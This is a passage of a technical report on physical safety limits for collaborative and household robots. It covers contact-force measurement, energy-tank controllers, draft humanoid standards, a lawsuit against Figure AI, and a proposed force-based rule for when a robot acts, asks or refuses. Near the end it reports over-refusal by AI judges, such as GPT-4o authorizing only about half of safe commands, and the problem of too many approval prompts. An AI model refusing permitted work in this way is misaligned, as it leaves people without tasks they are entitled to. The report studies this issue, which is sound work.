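Engineers have to measure trapped contact because the formula is unreliable for it. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 requires measuring contact forces and pressures. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* describes the usual instrument, in which a spring connects a striking plate to a force sensor in a rigid housing and a soft layer covers the plate. The tester chooses the spring and cover to imitate the body part, lays a pressure-sensitive film on top, fixes the device where the contact could happen and runs the robot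 at its normal or worst-case speed.

COVR, an EU-funded project on robot safety, published test protocols for robot arms in manufacturing. *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (measurement of peak pressure)* covers a robot that traps a body part against an obstacle, and *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object* (2021) covers a robot that hits a body part that can move freely.

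ISO (2023) then published its own test methods as ISO/PAS 5672. They cover pinching and crushing as well as impacts, and set out how to calibrate the instruments and report the results. For an impact, the tester can use a device whose measuring unit moves, or use a fixed device and convert the reading. Under the collision model, a reading of 500 N on a fixed device for a 10 kg robot corresponds to about 450 N on a free chest but only about 120 N on a free hand. Misjudging whether the hand is free would therefore cause a much larger error than a sensor fault would.

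ISO limits the document to professional use in industry and services, but says testers may apply its methods to consumer robots where they consider this appropriate. The document does not cover friction or shearing, which matter when a robot grips the arm of someone with fragile skin. It also gives no methods for identifying where contact might happen, which a kitchen robot would need for every new task.

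#### How far the readings vary

Instruments from different makers give fairly similar readings. IFA's *Correct evaluation of collaborative robot safety* (2021) reports typical differences of 5 to 10 percent of the maximum force under the same load. In *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices*, Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont (2022) tested three devices with a linear motor and a pendulum. The peak forces differed by 5 percent on average, though in one case the device oscillated.

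Differences in procedure are harder to judge. In *Analysis of Interlaboratory Safety Related Tests*, Scibilia, Valori and colleagues (2021) had different laboratories carry out the same contact tests because users were still unsure how to measure reliably. In *Proficiency Testing for Contact Force Evaluation in Collaborative Robot Systems*, Rathmair, Haspl and Hofbaur (2021) also found no uniform procedure and proposed three rounds of comparisons between laboratories. Both papers predate ISO's test methods, which should have removed some of the confusion.

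The position of the contact affects the measured force more than the choice of instrument does. In the tests on the imitation hand, moving the contact point 10 to 20 cm closer to the robot's base raised the force by 27 to 46 percent at the same speed. A measurement at one position therefore gives little information about the force elsewhere in the robot's reach.

#### Whether the device behaves like a body

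Measuring instruments can give matching readings that are all inaccurate for the human body. In *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) note that the stiffness values in ISO/TS 15066 came from a literature survey and that nobody had checked them on people. They derived new values from the Magdeburg impact tests.

They found that the body, unlike a single spring, gives way easily at first and then stiffens. The back of the hand has a stiffness of 28 N/mm up to a force of about 70 N, and 48 N/mm above that. The table compares the specification's values with the stiffer part of the new curves.

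| Test point | Stiffness, 2016 (N/mm) | Stiffness measured (N/mm) | Recommended spring (N/mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 150 | 233 | 150 |
| Chewing muscle | 75 | 16 | 25 |
| Breastbone | 25 | 26 | 40 |
| Abdominal muscle | 10 | 1.7 | 10 |
| Back of the hand | 75 | 48 | 75 |
| Shin | 60 | 144 | 150 |

The recommended springs are mostly stiffer than the tissue because the soft cover makes the whole device more compliant. With the cover, a 75 N/mm spring behaves like one of 47.5 N/mm, which suits the back of the hand. But the stiffest spring, at 150 N/mm, behaves like one of only 74 N/mm, which is about half the stiffness of the shin and a third of that of the forehead. Force in the collision model rises with the square root of the stiffness, so a device with this spring could understate the force on a shin by up to 28 percent.

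The pressure film makes it difficult to find a better cover. Only a very soft layer would imitate the body's soft initial response, but the film wrinkles on such a layer and shows false peaks. Behrens and Zimmermann found that a firm, rubber-like layer 7 mm thick keeps the film flat, but it is far too stiff to imitate that response. They gave priority to the pressure reading.

Behrens and Zimmermann also draw on a study that Fraunhofer IFF carried out for Panasonic with hard probes of three sizes. The average force that volunteers accepted depended on the size of the probe, but the average depth of the dent it made hardly did. They infer that the depth of the dent may determine whether a contact hurts, which would help explain why a force limit holds only for contacts like those in the test it came from.

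#### The cost of testing every contact

Measurement also takes time. Kirschner and colleagues took 0.87 hours and about six attempts to find the highest acceptable speed for one contact point and one body part. Testing three contact points with two body parts would take 5.2 hours, not counting pressure measurements. The engineer would have to repeat the work after every change to the cell, and a general-purpose robot may change its task every few minutes. Kirschner and colleagues conclude that the time needed for measurement makes flexible workplaces uneconomical.

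Their remedy is to measure each robot model in advance and publish maps of the force to expect on each body part at each speed and position. An engineer could read off a promising speed and confirm it with a few tests. A household robot could store the map and consult it before moving. However, the map would describe only the bare arm, not a box or tray the robot has picked up.

### Holding the robot to a limit

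Engineers can also build the limit into the controller, so that the robot keeps to it in every task. A robot that can reliably keep to the limit may be able to slow down where it would otherwise have to ask.

The simplest method is for the controller to calculate the speed limit for the body part at risk and keep the robot within it. This requires a perception system that can tell a chest from a face and a free hand from a trapped one. Zanella and colleagues report that most industrial installations have no such system and assume the worst case. For a Franka arm, that is a trapped face, where the limit is 0.10 m/s. At that speed, the robot takes six seconds to move 60 cm. With good perception and nobody trapped, it could move more than ten times as fast near the arms or torso.

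#### Softer and lighter arms

A controller can also change how the arm responds to contact. In impedance control, the motors act like a spring between the robot's hand and its target. If something blocks the hand 20 cm short of the target, the hand pushes with 200 N at a spring stiffness of 1,000 N/m, but with only 60 N at 300 N/m. Zanella and colleagues describe controllers that reduce this stiffness whenever the stored energy approaches a limit. Lower stiffness makes the arm less accurate. At 300 N/m, a mug that weighs 3 N more than the controller is set for pulls the hand down by a centimetre.

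Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi change the arm's apparent mass instead. Their controller measures the contact force and drives the motors so that the arm yields as if it were lighter, which raises its speed limit. In a simulation of a three-jointed arm near a person's abdomen, halving the apparent mass cut the time for a movement from 3.9 to 2.8 seconds. The method assumes error-free force readings and an accurate model of the arm's inertia, and setting the apparent mass too low can make the arm vibrate. The controller also cannot respond until its sensors register the contact, so a hard, short blow may be largely over before the arm begins to yield as a lighter one would.

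#### How an energy tank works

An energy tank is a software record of how much energy the controller may still give the robot. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* demonstrates one in a simulation of a KUKA arm moving past a person's chest and then the shoulders.

The energy limit comes from modeling the body as a spring. At the transient force limit of 280 N, the chest, with a stiffness of 25,000 N/m, stores 280² / (2 × 25,000) = 1.6 joules. The arm starts at rest and the energy tank starts with 5.0 joules. The controller keeps the tank from falling below 3.4 joules, so the arm can draw at most 1.6 joules.

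Every millisecond, the controller multiplies the force it is about to apply by the arm's velocity and the length of the time step. This gives the energy the command would add to the arm's motion, which the controller deducts from the tank. When the arm brakes, the energy returns to the tank. If a command would take the tank below its floor of 3.4 joules, the controller scales the force down but keeps its direction. The energy in the tank and the arm's kinetic energy always add up to 5.0 joules, so the arm's kinetic energy never exceeds 1.6 joules. When the shoulders become the nearest body part, their limit of 2.5 joules applies, so the controller lowers the floor to 2.5 joules.

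The tank needs no model of the arm's inertia because it uses only force and movement. It can also prevent dangers that a speed cap misses. Late in the simulation, the arm slowed below the speed cap for the shoulders because its posture and joint motion had already brought its kinetic energy to 2.5 joules. A speed cap alone would have let the arm exceed the energy limit.

In the simulation, the arm also moves faster than the speed caps for much of the task. However, the speed caps and energy limits are not directly comparable, because the caps of 0.29 m/s for the chest and 0.37 m/s for the shoulders are based on the quasi-static force limits, while the energy limits are based on the transient force limits, which are twice as high. Basing the caps on the transient limits too would double them to 0.58 and 0.74 m/s.

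The tank is stricter than the specification when the person is free to move. Zanella and colleagues point out that capping the robot's total kinetic energy at what the tissue can store amounts to assuming that the person is trapped. For a 10 kg robot near a free hand, the cap would be 0.5 joules, while the specification's formula allows 9.2 joules.

Switching to a lower limit is a weak point because the arm needs time to lose energy. If the person turns and the chest becomes the nearest body part again, an arm carrying 2.5 joules is 0.9 joules over the limit. The paper doesn't prove that such switches are safe or test the method on a real robot, and leaves both to future work.

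#### Safety filters and the problem of power

A safety filter sits between the robot's main controller and its motors. It takes each command and returns the closest one that keeps the robot within its limits. Many filters use control barrier functions, which are mathematical conditions that keep the robot's speed or energy within a permitted range. Safety filters suit robots controlled by learned models because they work regardless of how the model produced a command. Their guarantee depends on accurate information, so if the cameras mistake a face for a shoulder, the filter will enforce the wrong limit.

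Filters and tanks that limit energy have another weakness, because harm also depends on how fast the energy reaches the person. A robot that delivers 1.6 joules over two seconds gives a gentle push of less than one watt. In a bump to the chest, the same energy arrives in about 28 milliseconds, at an average of 57 watts. Zanella and colleagues conclude that limiting a robot's energy does not limit its power, and that a robot within its energy limit can still make sudden, hazardous movements.

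Engineers can limit power by adding damping to the controller or by restricting how fast energy may leave the tank. Combining a power limit with an energy limit is difficult. Zanella and colleagues describe a recent design that uses barrier functions on the tank itself and can strictly enforce an upper limit on either energy or power, but not both at once.

#### Slow pressure

The tank in the KUKA simulation has another limitation that matters for a robot that holds on to people. To avoid slowing the arm unnecessarily, the controller adds any energy the arm loses to its surroundings back to the tank. When the arm presses slowly on a person, the energy that compresses their body returns to the tank. The arm's kinetic energy stays close to zero, so the controller doesn't intervene as the force rises. Once the arm stops moving, it does no work, so the tank doesn't limit how hard it pushes.

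A robot that steadies someone's elbow therefore needs a direct limit on its grip force, whatever else its controller does. It also needs a limit suited to long contact. Zanella and colleagues note that current standards pay little attention to sustained contact, where a load that is harmless for a second may strain muscles and joints if it continues or recurs.

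## The 2025 standard and general-purpose robots

In February 2025, ISO published the second edition of ISO 10218-2, which covers industrial robots, and moved most of ISO/TS 15066 into it, including the force and pressure limits. ISO wrote this standard for factories and is still drafting the ones for humanoids, so engineers have much less guidance on which limits apply to a humanoid in a kitchen.

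### Are the limits binding?

BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the identical British edition, has the limits in Annex M, unchanged from 2016, and guidance on checking them in Annex N. Annex M is "informative", as the old annex was, so the limits did not become mandatory when they moved from a technical specification into a full international standard. Annex L, which contains the method for calculating the protective gap in speed and separation monitoring, is "normative", so engineers who use that mode and claim to follow the standard have to apply it.

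The standard's requirements are in its numbered clauses, including one on power and force limiting and one on verifying biomechanical limits. The measurements that Hartmann and colleagues list among the new requirements are therefore compulsory, while the values in Annex M are guidance.

In practice, an engineer who uses values other than Annex M's will probably have to justify them. The Magdeburg researchers' proposed impact limit of 110 N for the breastbone would be easy to justify, because it is far lower than Annex M's 280 N. Their 330 N limit for the palm would be harder to justify because it is higher than Annex M's 280 N, even though it comes from tests on volunteers and Annex M's limit does not.

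Following the standard is voluntary. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, though, a machine that complies with its normative clauses gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it meets the corresponding legal safety requirements. The force and pressure limits are in Annex M, which is not normative, so keeping to them does not earn the presumption on its own.

Nelson Shea (2025) writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* that ISO/TS 15066 will become its own standard "in due course", and Zanella and colleagues expect a future revision to keep the same number. Neither gives a date or indicates whether the limits will change.

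### What counts as an application

Under the 2025 edition, only a complete application can count as collaborative, so engineers have to validate everything in it. Nelson Shea lists the robot, the end effector (the gripper or tool), the intended use, the task program and the workpieces.

For example, BSI notes that two applications of the same kind can carry different risks if one robot handles a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, and the other handles a large but harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. A manufacturer that builds force limiting into an arm still cannot know what the arm will hold.

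In a factory cell, the engineer settles all of this before the robot starts work. With a general-purpose robot, most of it stays open:

- **The tool and the workpiece** change whenever the robot picks something up.
- **The task program** does not exist in advance. A learned model generates the movements as the robot goes along, and may generate different ones for the same request.
- **The intended use** may be as broad as "help around the house", which doesn't tell an engineer which contacts to test.

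The surroundings change too, and with them whether a contact is transient or quasi-static.

Testing every combination would take too long. Kirschner and colleagues estimated that testing three contact points and two body parts would take 5.2 hours. At that rate per object, 100 household objects would take 520 hours, or 13 working weeks. The results would cover only one set of positions in the robot's reach, and any new object brought into the home would need more tests.

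A company could instead validate the worst case. It would define the application as "moving any object on this list", test the heaviest object and the narrowest edge against a trapped body part, and limit the robot to the resulting speed for every object. This is reasonable for a humanoid that moves a few kinds of bin in a warehouse, but it makes the robot slow. A Franka arm would always be limited to the 0.10 m/s allowed for a trapped face. The list must also be complete, and if the robot may pick up a kitchen knife, no speed is acceptable in the worst case.

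It is also unclear who would be responsible for the validation. Nelson Shea points out that the requirements of ISO 10218-2 apply to whoever does the integration, including users who put their own equipment together. A factory that gives its humanoid a new tool and a new job has arguably integrated a new application. By the same logic, a family would become an integrator every time it asked its robot to do something new, but families will not measure contact forces before each new task, such as closing a drawer.

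### Working adults only

The standard covers industrial environments, which BSI describes as workplaces where public access is barred or restricted and the people allowed in are working adults, so it does not apply to families. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) excludes consumer products for household use, service robots that the public can reach, healthcare, aids for people with physical impairments, and lifting or transporting people. It also excludes hazards that arise when the public or non-working adults have access.

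All four kitchen steps are outside the standard's scope because they happen in a home. Steadying the elbow may also be excluded as healthcare or as an aid for someone with an impairment. Carrying the box would be only partly covered even in a factory, because ISO excludes the hazards of mobility when a robot is mounted on a mobile platform.

A company can still borrow the numbers for a household robot, but simple attempts to adapt them to other people can go wrong.

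Children are a good example. Suppose an engineer wants a speed limit for a robot that might bump into a child's chest, and changes only the effective mass in the formula, from the adult's 40 kg to an assumed 15 kg. For a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg, the reduced mass falls from 8 to 6 kg, and the result is

v_max = 280 / √(6 × 25,000) = 0.72 m/s

That is faster than the 0.63 m/s allowed for an adult, because the formula treats a lighter body as easier to push away but still uses an adult's force limit. A safe speed limit for a child would need a force limit for children, which Annex M does not have.

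A robot arm's height also matters, because an arm moving 1.1 m above the floor is level with a standing adult's abdomen and with the head of a typical six-year-old, where the annex allows no impact.

### Standards still in draft

ISO is working on standards that better fit humanoids and household robots. It normally takes a standard through a working draft, a committee draft, a draft for public comment and a final draft before publishing it.

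| Document | Robots it covers | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing industrial robots, including legged ones | Committee draft |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots in personal and commercial use | Final draft, awaiting approval |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Working draft |

Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a summary of a guide prepared for the French trade publication Robot Magazine, reported on 21 September 2026 that ISO had published none of the five texts on humanoid and legged robots that the guide examined. These included ISO 25785-1 and the new ISO 13482.

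ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, the draft of ISO 25785-1, is the closest match for a humanoid that walks around a factory. The limits in Annex M were not designed for the hazard of a robot losing its balance. A fixed arm can stop when it touches someone, but a robot that must move its legs to stay upright may fall if its motors cut out. A 60 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops by half a metre releases almost 300 joules, compared with the 1.6 joules that the chest stores at Annex M's impact limit. The draft also covers only industrial environments, so it will not apply in the kitchen.

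The revision of ISO 13482 matters most for homes. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes the revision as covering personal and commercial uses and taking physical contact between people and robots into account in its requirements. The public summary contains no force or pressure values and does not mention children or frail people. The final text could include limits or leave manufacturers to choose and defend their own. The 2014 edition remains current until ISO publishes the revision.

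ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, the working draft of ISO 25874, does acknowledge that service robots may be used with people of "any age or ability". The draft was still at an early stage in April 2026, and its public summary does not mention contact limits either.

Of these documents, only ISO 10218-2 is known to contain limits for each body region, and its limits are for working adults. A standards committee that wanted limits for children would have very little to base them on. None of the volunteer studies from Mainz, Magdeburg or South Korea included children, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to let researchers press on a child until it hurt. The standards committee would have to extrapolate from adults or use injury data, and add a safety margin that no experiment had checked. Careful experiments may be possible with frail older people.

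Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, found a similar gap across 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards, and key standards were adapted more slowly than the technology developed.

### The law arrives first

The EU's new Machinery Regulation will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. According to Le Fil Robotique, the recent changes to the timetable of the EU's AI Act do not delay that date. Manufacturers will have to show that their humanoids meet the Regulation's safety requirements before any harmonised standard fully describes how to make a walking humanoid safe.

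Even for ordinary industrial robots, the link between the standard and the new law is incomplete. BSI includes an annex matching the clauses of ISO 10218-2 to the requirements of the old Directive, but not one for the Regulation. Somebody will presumably have to provide one before complying with the standard can create the same presumption of conformity under the new law.

Le Fil Robotique also stresses that the applicable standards depend on what a robot does, not on what it looks like. The same humanoid may come under one standard on a production line and another as a service robot. Buyers therefore need to decide where the robot will work, what it will do and who it will meet before they talk to a manufacturer. However, a general-purpose robot is attractive mainly because buyers do not have to decide all that in advance.

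### Twenty times the threshold of pain

A lawsuit against Figure AI, a humanoid robot maker, shows how hard it is to interpret a force value without the details that a standard requires. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, alleging that Figure fired him for raising safety concerns.

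The complaint quoted in Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* alleges that, during impact tests in July 2025, the robot moved at "super-human speed" and produced forces "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". Gruendel calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* identifies the robot as the Figure 02, a model that had worked on a BMW assembly line for 11 months.

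Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and called the claims "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". No ruling or settlement appears to have been publicly reported as of early December 2026, so the allegations remain unproven.

A verdict might not settle how hard the robot can hit, because either Gruendel or Figure could win whether or not the measurements were right. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a note by a French law firm, explains that the claims rest on Californian laws against retaliation. One protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. Another presumes retaliation if an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions, unless the employer can show otherwise.

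The passages that Gizmodo and Landymore quote do not identify the threshold. ISO/TS 15066 is an obvious candidate, but it has many limits, and its force limits are meant to prevent injury, not pain. The table shows what "twenty times" would mean for several possible thresholds.

| Possible threshold | Value (N) | Twenty times the value (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Median pain onset at the chewing muscle, Mainz | 15 | 300 |
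| Annex M limit for clamping the face | 65 | 1,300 |
| Annex M limit for clamping the forehead | 130 | 2,600 |
| Annex M limit for an impact to the chest or hand | 280 | 5,600 |
| Annex M limit for an impact to the thigh | 440 | 8,800 |

The largest result is 29 times the smallest, and "twenty times the threshold" could describe collisions at very different speeds. According to the collision formula, a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg would reach 1,300 N on a trapped face at 1.5 m/s, a brisk arm movement. The same robot would have to travel at 12.5 m/s, or 45 km/h, to reach 5,600 N on the chest of someone free to move back.

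The figure might also refer to pressure. Twenty times the highest forehead limit is 2,600 N/cm², which a push of only 26 N produces on one square millimetre. Such a pressure would be a reason to cover a sharp edge, but it would not show that the robot is unusually strong.

The contact time and the measuring method matter too. The reading could come from a brief spike or a sustained squeeze, and a rigidly mounted device could show about four times the force on a free hand. Annex M also has no head impact limit that could be multiplied, so a comparison with the skull would have to use a clamping limit or a value from another source.

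The claim about skull fractures narrows the range a little. If both statements describe the same blow, the fracture force that Gruendel used must be less than ten times the pain threshold. That would be less than 1,300 N if the threshold is the forehead's clamping limit, or less than 2,800 N if it is the 280 N impact limit. Whether a skull breaks also depends on where the blow lands and on the shape of the object. Gruendel's estimate was a calculation, and the quoted passages do not give its assumptions.

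Still, the allegation would be serious if accurate. Under every reading in the table, the force is well above what Annex M allows for that body part. A robot that can hit that hard needs reliable limits on speed and force before anyone works within its reach. Testers are right to look for the worst case, but the test does not show how fast the robot normally moves or how often it might hit someone.

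The complaint also alleges, in a passage quoted by Gizmodo, that a robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator next to an employee, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep in the steel door. If this happened as described, asking for confirmation would not have prevented it, because a robot can ask only about actions it plans, not about malfunctions.

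## How a confirmation rule based on force would work

A robot can often avoid an unsafe contact by slowing down, pushing less hard or turning a box around. Under a confirmation rule based on force, the robot should therefore look for such changes first and ask only when none of them is enough. No standard contains such a rule, and no published system appears to use one. The rule described here combines the limits and collision formula of ISO/TS 15066 with methods that researchers developed for other purposes.

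### From a planned step to a decision

Before each step, the robot or a separate safety program would:

1. List every body region that the robot, or anything it holds or pushes, could touch during the step.
2. Decide whether each region could be trapped, and assume that it could if this is unclear.
3. Predict the highest force and the highest pressure that the contact could produce.
4. Divide each prediction by the limit for that region and keep the larger ratio.
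5. Use the region with the largest ratio to decide whether to proceed, change the step, ask or refuse.

With F for force and p for pressure, the ratio for a region is

r = max(F / F_limit, p / p_limit)

A ratio of 0.5 means the contact would reach half the limit, and a ratio of 1.28 means it would exceed it by 28 percent.

The limits that apply depend on whether the contact would trap part of the person's body. A cautious rule would use the clamping limits for every contact that traps someone, unless the controller reliably backs the robot away.

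If the largest ratio is 1 or less, the robot proceeds without asking. If it is higher, the robot looks for a slower speed, a weaker push, another route or a better moment, and recalculates. It asks only if none of these changes brings the ratio down to 1 or less. It refuses if no force would be acceptable, as with a blade against the skin.

*EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how robots' planning models respond to hazards, sorts responses into similar categories. A model can clarify missing information, constrain an acceptable task with explicit safeguards, recover from a failure, or escalate to a human. Constraining the task corresponds to changing the step.

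The robot would try changing the step before asking, because questions take people's attention. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns of "approval fatigue", in which people who see too many prompts approve them reflexively. It recommends blocking dangerous actions, allowing low-risk ones automatically and sending only the rest to a person.

Getting a "yes" also doesn't reduce the force of the contact. If someone agrees to the robot closing a drawer without noticing that their hand is in the way, the drawer will hurt just as much. The robot should instead ask for something that would change the contact it predicts, such as "Could you move your hand?"

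The robot has to ask before it starts, because stopping a physical action midway can create risks of its own (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026, *Physical AI Safety*). For example, a robot that pauses for permission while holding a box over somebody's lap has probably increased the risk to that person.

A prediction can also go out of date during a long step. *LEASH* (2026) describes a safety system that checks the instruction before planning and each action before it begins. It checks again just before operations that may be irreversible, such as pouring or opening the gripper. A force rule needs a similar late check, because a hand that was on the table during planning may be in the drawer by the time the robot pushes.

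### A box carried past the chest

Suppose a robot carries a box past a standing person at 0.8 m/s, and the robot and box together have an effective mass of 10 kg. The person has room to step back. The reduced mass for the chest is 8 kg and its stiffness is 25,000 N/m, so the collision formula gives

F = 0.8 × √(8 × 25,000) = 358 N

The transient force limit for the chest is 280 N, so the force ratio is 358 ÷ 280 = 1.28. If a flat side of the box touches 20 cm² of the chest, the average pressure is 18 N/cm². The limit at the breastbone is 240 N/cm², so the pressure ratio is 0.07. Because the force ratio is above 1, the robot may not proceed as planned, even though the pressure is well below its limit.

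The robot does not need to ask, though, because it can slow down instead. The predicted force is proportional to speed and reaches the limit at 0.626 m/s. At 0.62 m/s, the force is 277 N and its ratio to the limit is 0.99. If the robot slows only for the two metres closest to the person, it loses about 0.7 seconds, which is less time than it would take to ask and get an answer.

The table shows what happens to the same step under other assumptions.

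| Situation | Force at 0.8 m/s (N) | Force limit (N) | Ratio | Speed that passes (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person can step back, 2016 limit | 358 | 280 | 1.28 | 0.62 |
| Person can step back, limit proposed in 2022 | 358 | 110 | 3.25 | 0.24 |
| Person has their back to a wall, 2016 limit for sustained contact | 400 | 140 | 2.86 | 0.28 |

In all three cases the robot can solve the problem by slowing down. Slowing down does not help if the person is sitting and the box is level with their face, because the specification allows no impact there at any speed. The robot would have to carry the box lower or take another route. If the kitchen is too narrow for either, it has a good reason to ask the person to move.

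Slowing down works so often because carrying a box does not require any force on the person. Contact would be an accident, and the robot can make it gentler by taking a little longer. Under a rule based on force, the robot would therefore ask few questions about carrying things and more about steps that need a certain force to succeed.

### A drawer closing on a finger

Suppose the robot pushes a drawer shut with 120 N, and a finger is caught between the drawer and its frame. The edge presses on a strip 15 mm long and 4 mm wide, an area of 0.6 cm². The average pressure is

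p = 120 / 0.6 = 200 N/cm²

The finger cannot move away, so the clamping limits apply. The 2016 force limit is 140 N for the whole hand, which gives a ratio of 0.86. The pressure limit depends on where the edge lands. The table compares the 2016 values that DGUV lists for the non-dominant hand with those that Behrens and colleagues proposed in 2022.

| Where the edge lands | 2016 limit (N/cm²) | Ratio | 2022 proposal (N/cm²) | Ratio |
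|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad of the index finger | 270 | 0.74 | 70 | 2.86 |
| End joint of the index finger | 220 | 0.91 | 150 | 1.33 |
| Back of the hand | 190 | 1.05 | 170 | 1.18 |

The push passes the 2016 limits at both points on the finger, so the robot closes the drawer without asking. Under the 2022 proposal, it fails at both points, but only on pressure, since its 120 N force is below the proposed limits of 150 N for the finger pad and 160 N for the end joint. A robot that checked only force would therefore close the drawer without asking under the proposal too.

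The 2016 result also depends on how precisely the robot can locate the hand. If it can only detect that some part of the hand is near the opening, it should use the lowest value for the hand region, which is 190 N/cm² for the back of the hand. The push fails the test at that value.

Even the pass on the finger is doubtful, because 200 N/cm² is an average and the limits apply to the peak. A peak just over 10 percent above the average would exceed the limit at the end joint. Under the Mainz plunger, the peak at the fingertip was about six times the average. Behrens and colleagues also cite earlier work that classes a contact area of 0.5 cm² as sharp, and this edge is only slightly larger, at 0.6 cm². The specification does not allow sharp contact.

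The robot's next move depends on how much force it takes to close the drawer. The 2022 proposal allows 90 N on the end joint and 42 N on the finger pad, by the same simple arithmetic. If the drawer closes with 40 N, the robot can push more gently without asking. If it sticks and needs 120 N, a gentler push won't close it, so the robot should wait until the person's hand is gone or ask them to move it.

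### Why use a published limit?

The rule is attractive mainly because outsiders can check it. The limits are public, so a tester can put a measuring device in the drawer, compare the reading with the robot's prediction, and see whether the robot asked when it should have. If a robot instead asks whenever its model classifies a step as risky, the tester can count its mistakes but has no physical quantity to compare with that classification.

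The limits also differ by body part. A sustained push of 120 N is 55 percent of the force limit for the thigh but 185 percent of the limit for the face. A rule based on distance, or on one force threshold for the whole body, would treat both contacts the same.

A fixed limit also stays the same however someone words the request. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) cites a benchmark where an AI agent's rate of acting varied by tens of percentage points between equivalent phrasings. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which is mainly about securing robots against hijacking, includes force in a risk score that sets how many approvals an action needs. The language model cannot lower the risk class by describing the action differently.

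This independence is only partial because the rule, like a safety filter, applies the wrong limit if the robot's cameras misidentify the body region.

### Robots that ask when they are unsure

Existing robots that ask for help usually do so because they are unsure what to do. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential method called KnowNo. In one example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The robot should ask which one the person means, especially since the metal bowl may be unsafe in a microwave.

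KnowNo has a language model write four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a confidence score to each. These scores are unreliable on their own, so the researchers calibrate them on 400 example scenarios with known right answers. For a target success rate of 85 percent, they choose a cutoff that keeps the right answer in roughly 85 percent of the examples. In a new situation, the robot discards every option below the cutoff. It acts if exactly one option remains and asks a person otherwise.

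This technique, conformal prediction, guarantees the chosen success rate if new situations resemble the calibration examples and people answer correctly. It does not guarantee few questions:

| Test on a real robot | Success without help | Success with KnowNo | How often KnowNo asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food on a table | 38% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Clearing items in an office kitchen | 51% | 76% | 67% of trials |

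These tasks are deliberately ambiguous, so a robot at home might ask less often. Still, a robot that asked at more than half of its steps would soon frustrate its owner.

KnowNo also assumes the robot can carry out whichever step it chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. Its system samples several movements and uses a learned model of the world to predict what the cameras would see after each. A second model describes the predicted images in words, and a calibrated check selects the descriptions that match the request. If several match, the robot asks what the person wants. If none match, it asks a person to correct its movements. The system did 30 percent better in ambiguous situations than earlier methods without calibration.

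These systems would not help the person whose finger is in the drawer. The instruction "Close the drawer" is clear, and the robot may be able to carry it out, so it would not ask first. The predicted images might show the hand, but they don't give a force in newtons to compare with a limit.

Other systems ask for help only after an action fails. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), a language model plans the robot's actions and can call a remote operator when one fails, such as grasping an object. Asking after the failure is sensible when the robot has dropped a cup, but it is too late to prevent an injury such as a crushed finger.

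### Robots that judge whether a step is dangerous

Some newer systems check commands for danger as well as ambiguity. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which checks a command before the robot plans how to carry it out. A language model lists possible hazards from the task, the surroundings and the user. The system matches each hazard to a template that people wrote in advance, then uses fixed rules to authorize the command, reject it or defer to the user. It rejects the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented, and asks the user a question if critical information is missing.

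The team tested SafeGate on 230 written commands. It authorized 92.8 percent of the safe ones and none of the unsafe ones. GPT-4o, used alone as a judge, also authorized no unsafe commands, but it authorized only 51.8 percent of the safe ones. Two older systems based on predefined constraints authorized 26 and 39 percent of the unsafe commands. SafeGate was weaker at asking, since it deferred on only 28.3 percent of the commands the team considered ambiguous.

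SafeGate takes only its general approach to hazards from ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots. It does not calculate contact force or compare it with the limits in ISO/TS 15066. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether models recognize physical danger, not whether they can predict how hard a drawer will press.

Derner's system, CATWAY, handles the choice between acting, asking and refusing more formally. It assigns a cost to each mistake. Carrying out an unsafe instruction costs 20, refusing a clear one costs 4, asking about a clear one costs 1 and asking about an unsafe one costs 2. If p is the probability that an instruction is clear rather than unsafe, the expected costs are:

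- 20 × (1 − p) for acting
- p + 2 × (1 − p) for asking
- 4 × p for refusing

To keep the average penalty lowest, the robot should act when p is above 18/19 (about 95 percent), refuse when p is below 40 percent, and ask in between. In tests of written decisions by three small language models, CATWAY carried out none of 142 unsafe instructions. Its average penalty on household instructions was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler approaches.

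Derner compares CATWAY with eleven earlier systems that decide whether to act, ask or refuse. The earlier systems rely on uncertainty scores, hazard rules or risk estimates, and Derner does not list any of them as using predicted contact force to decide.

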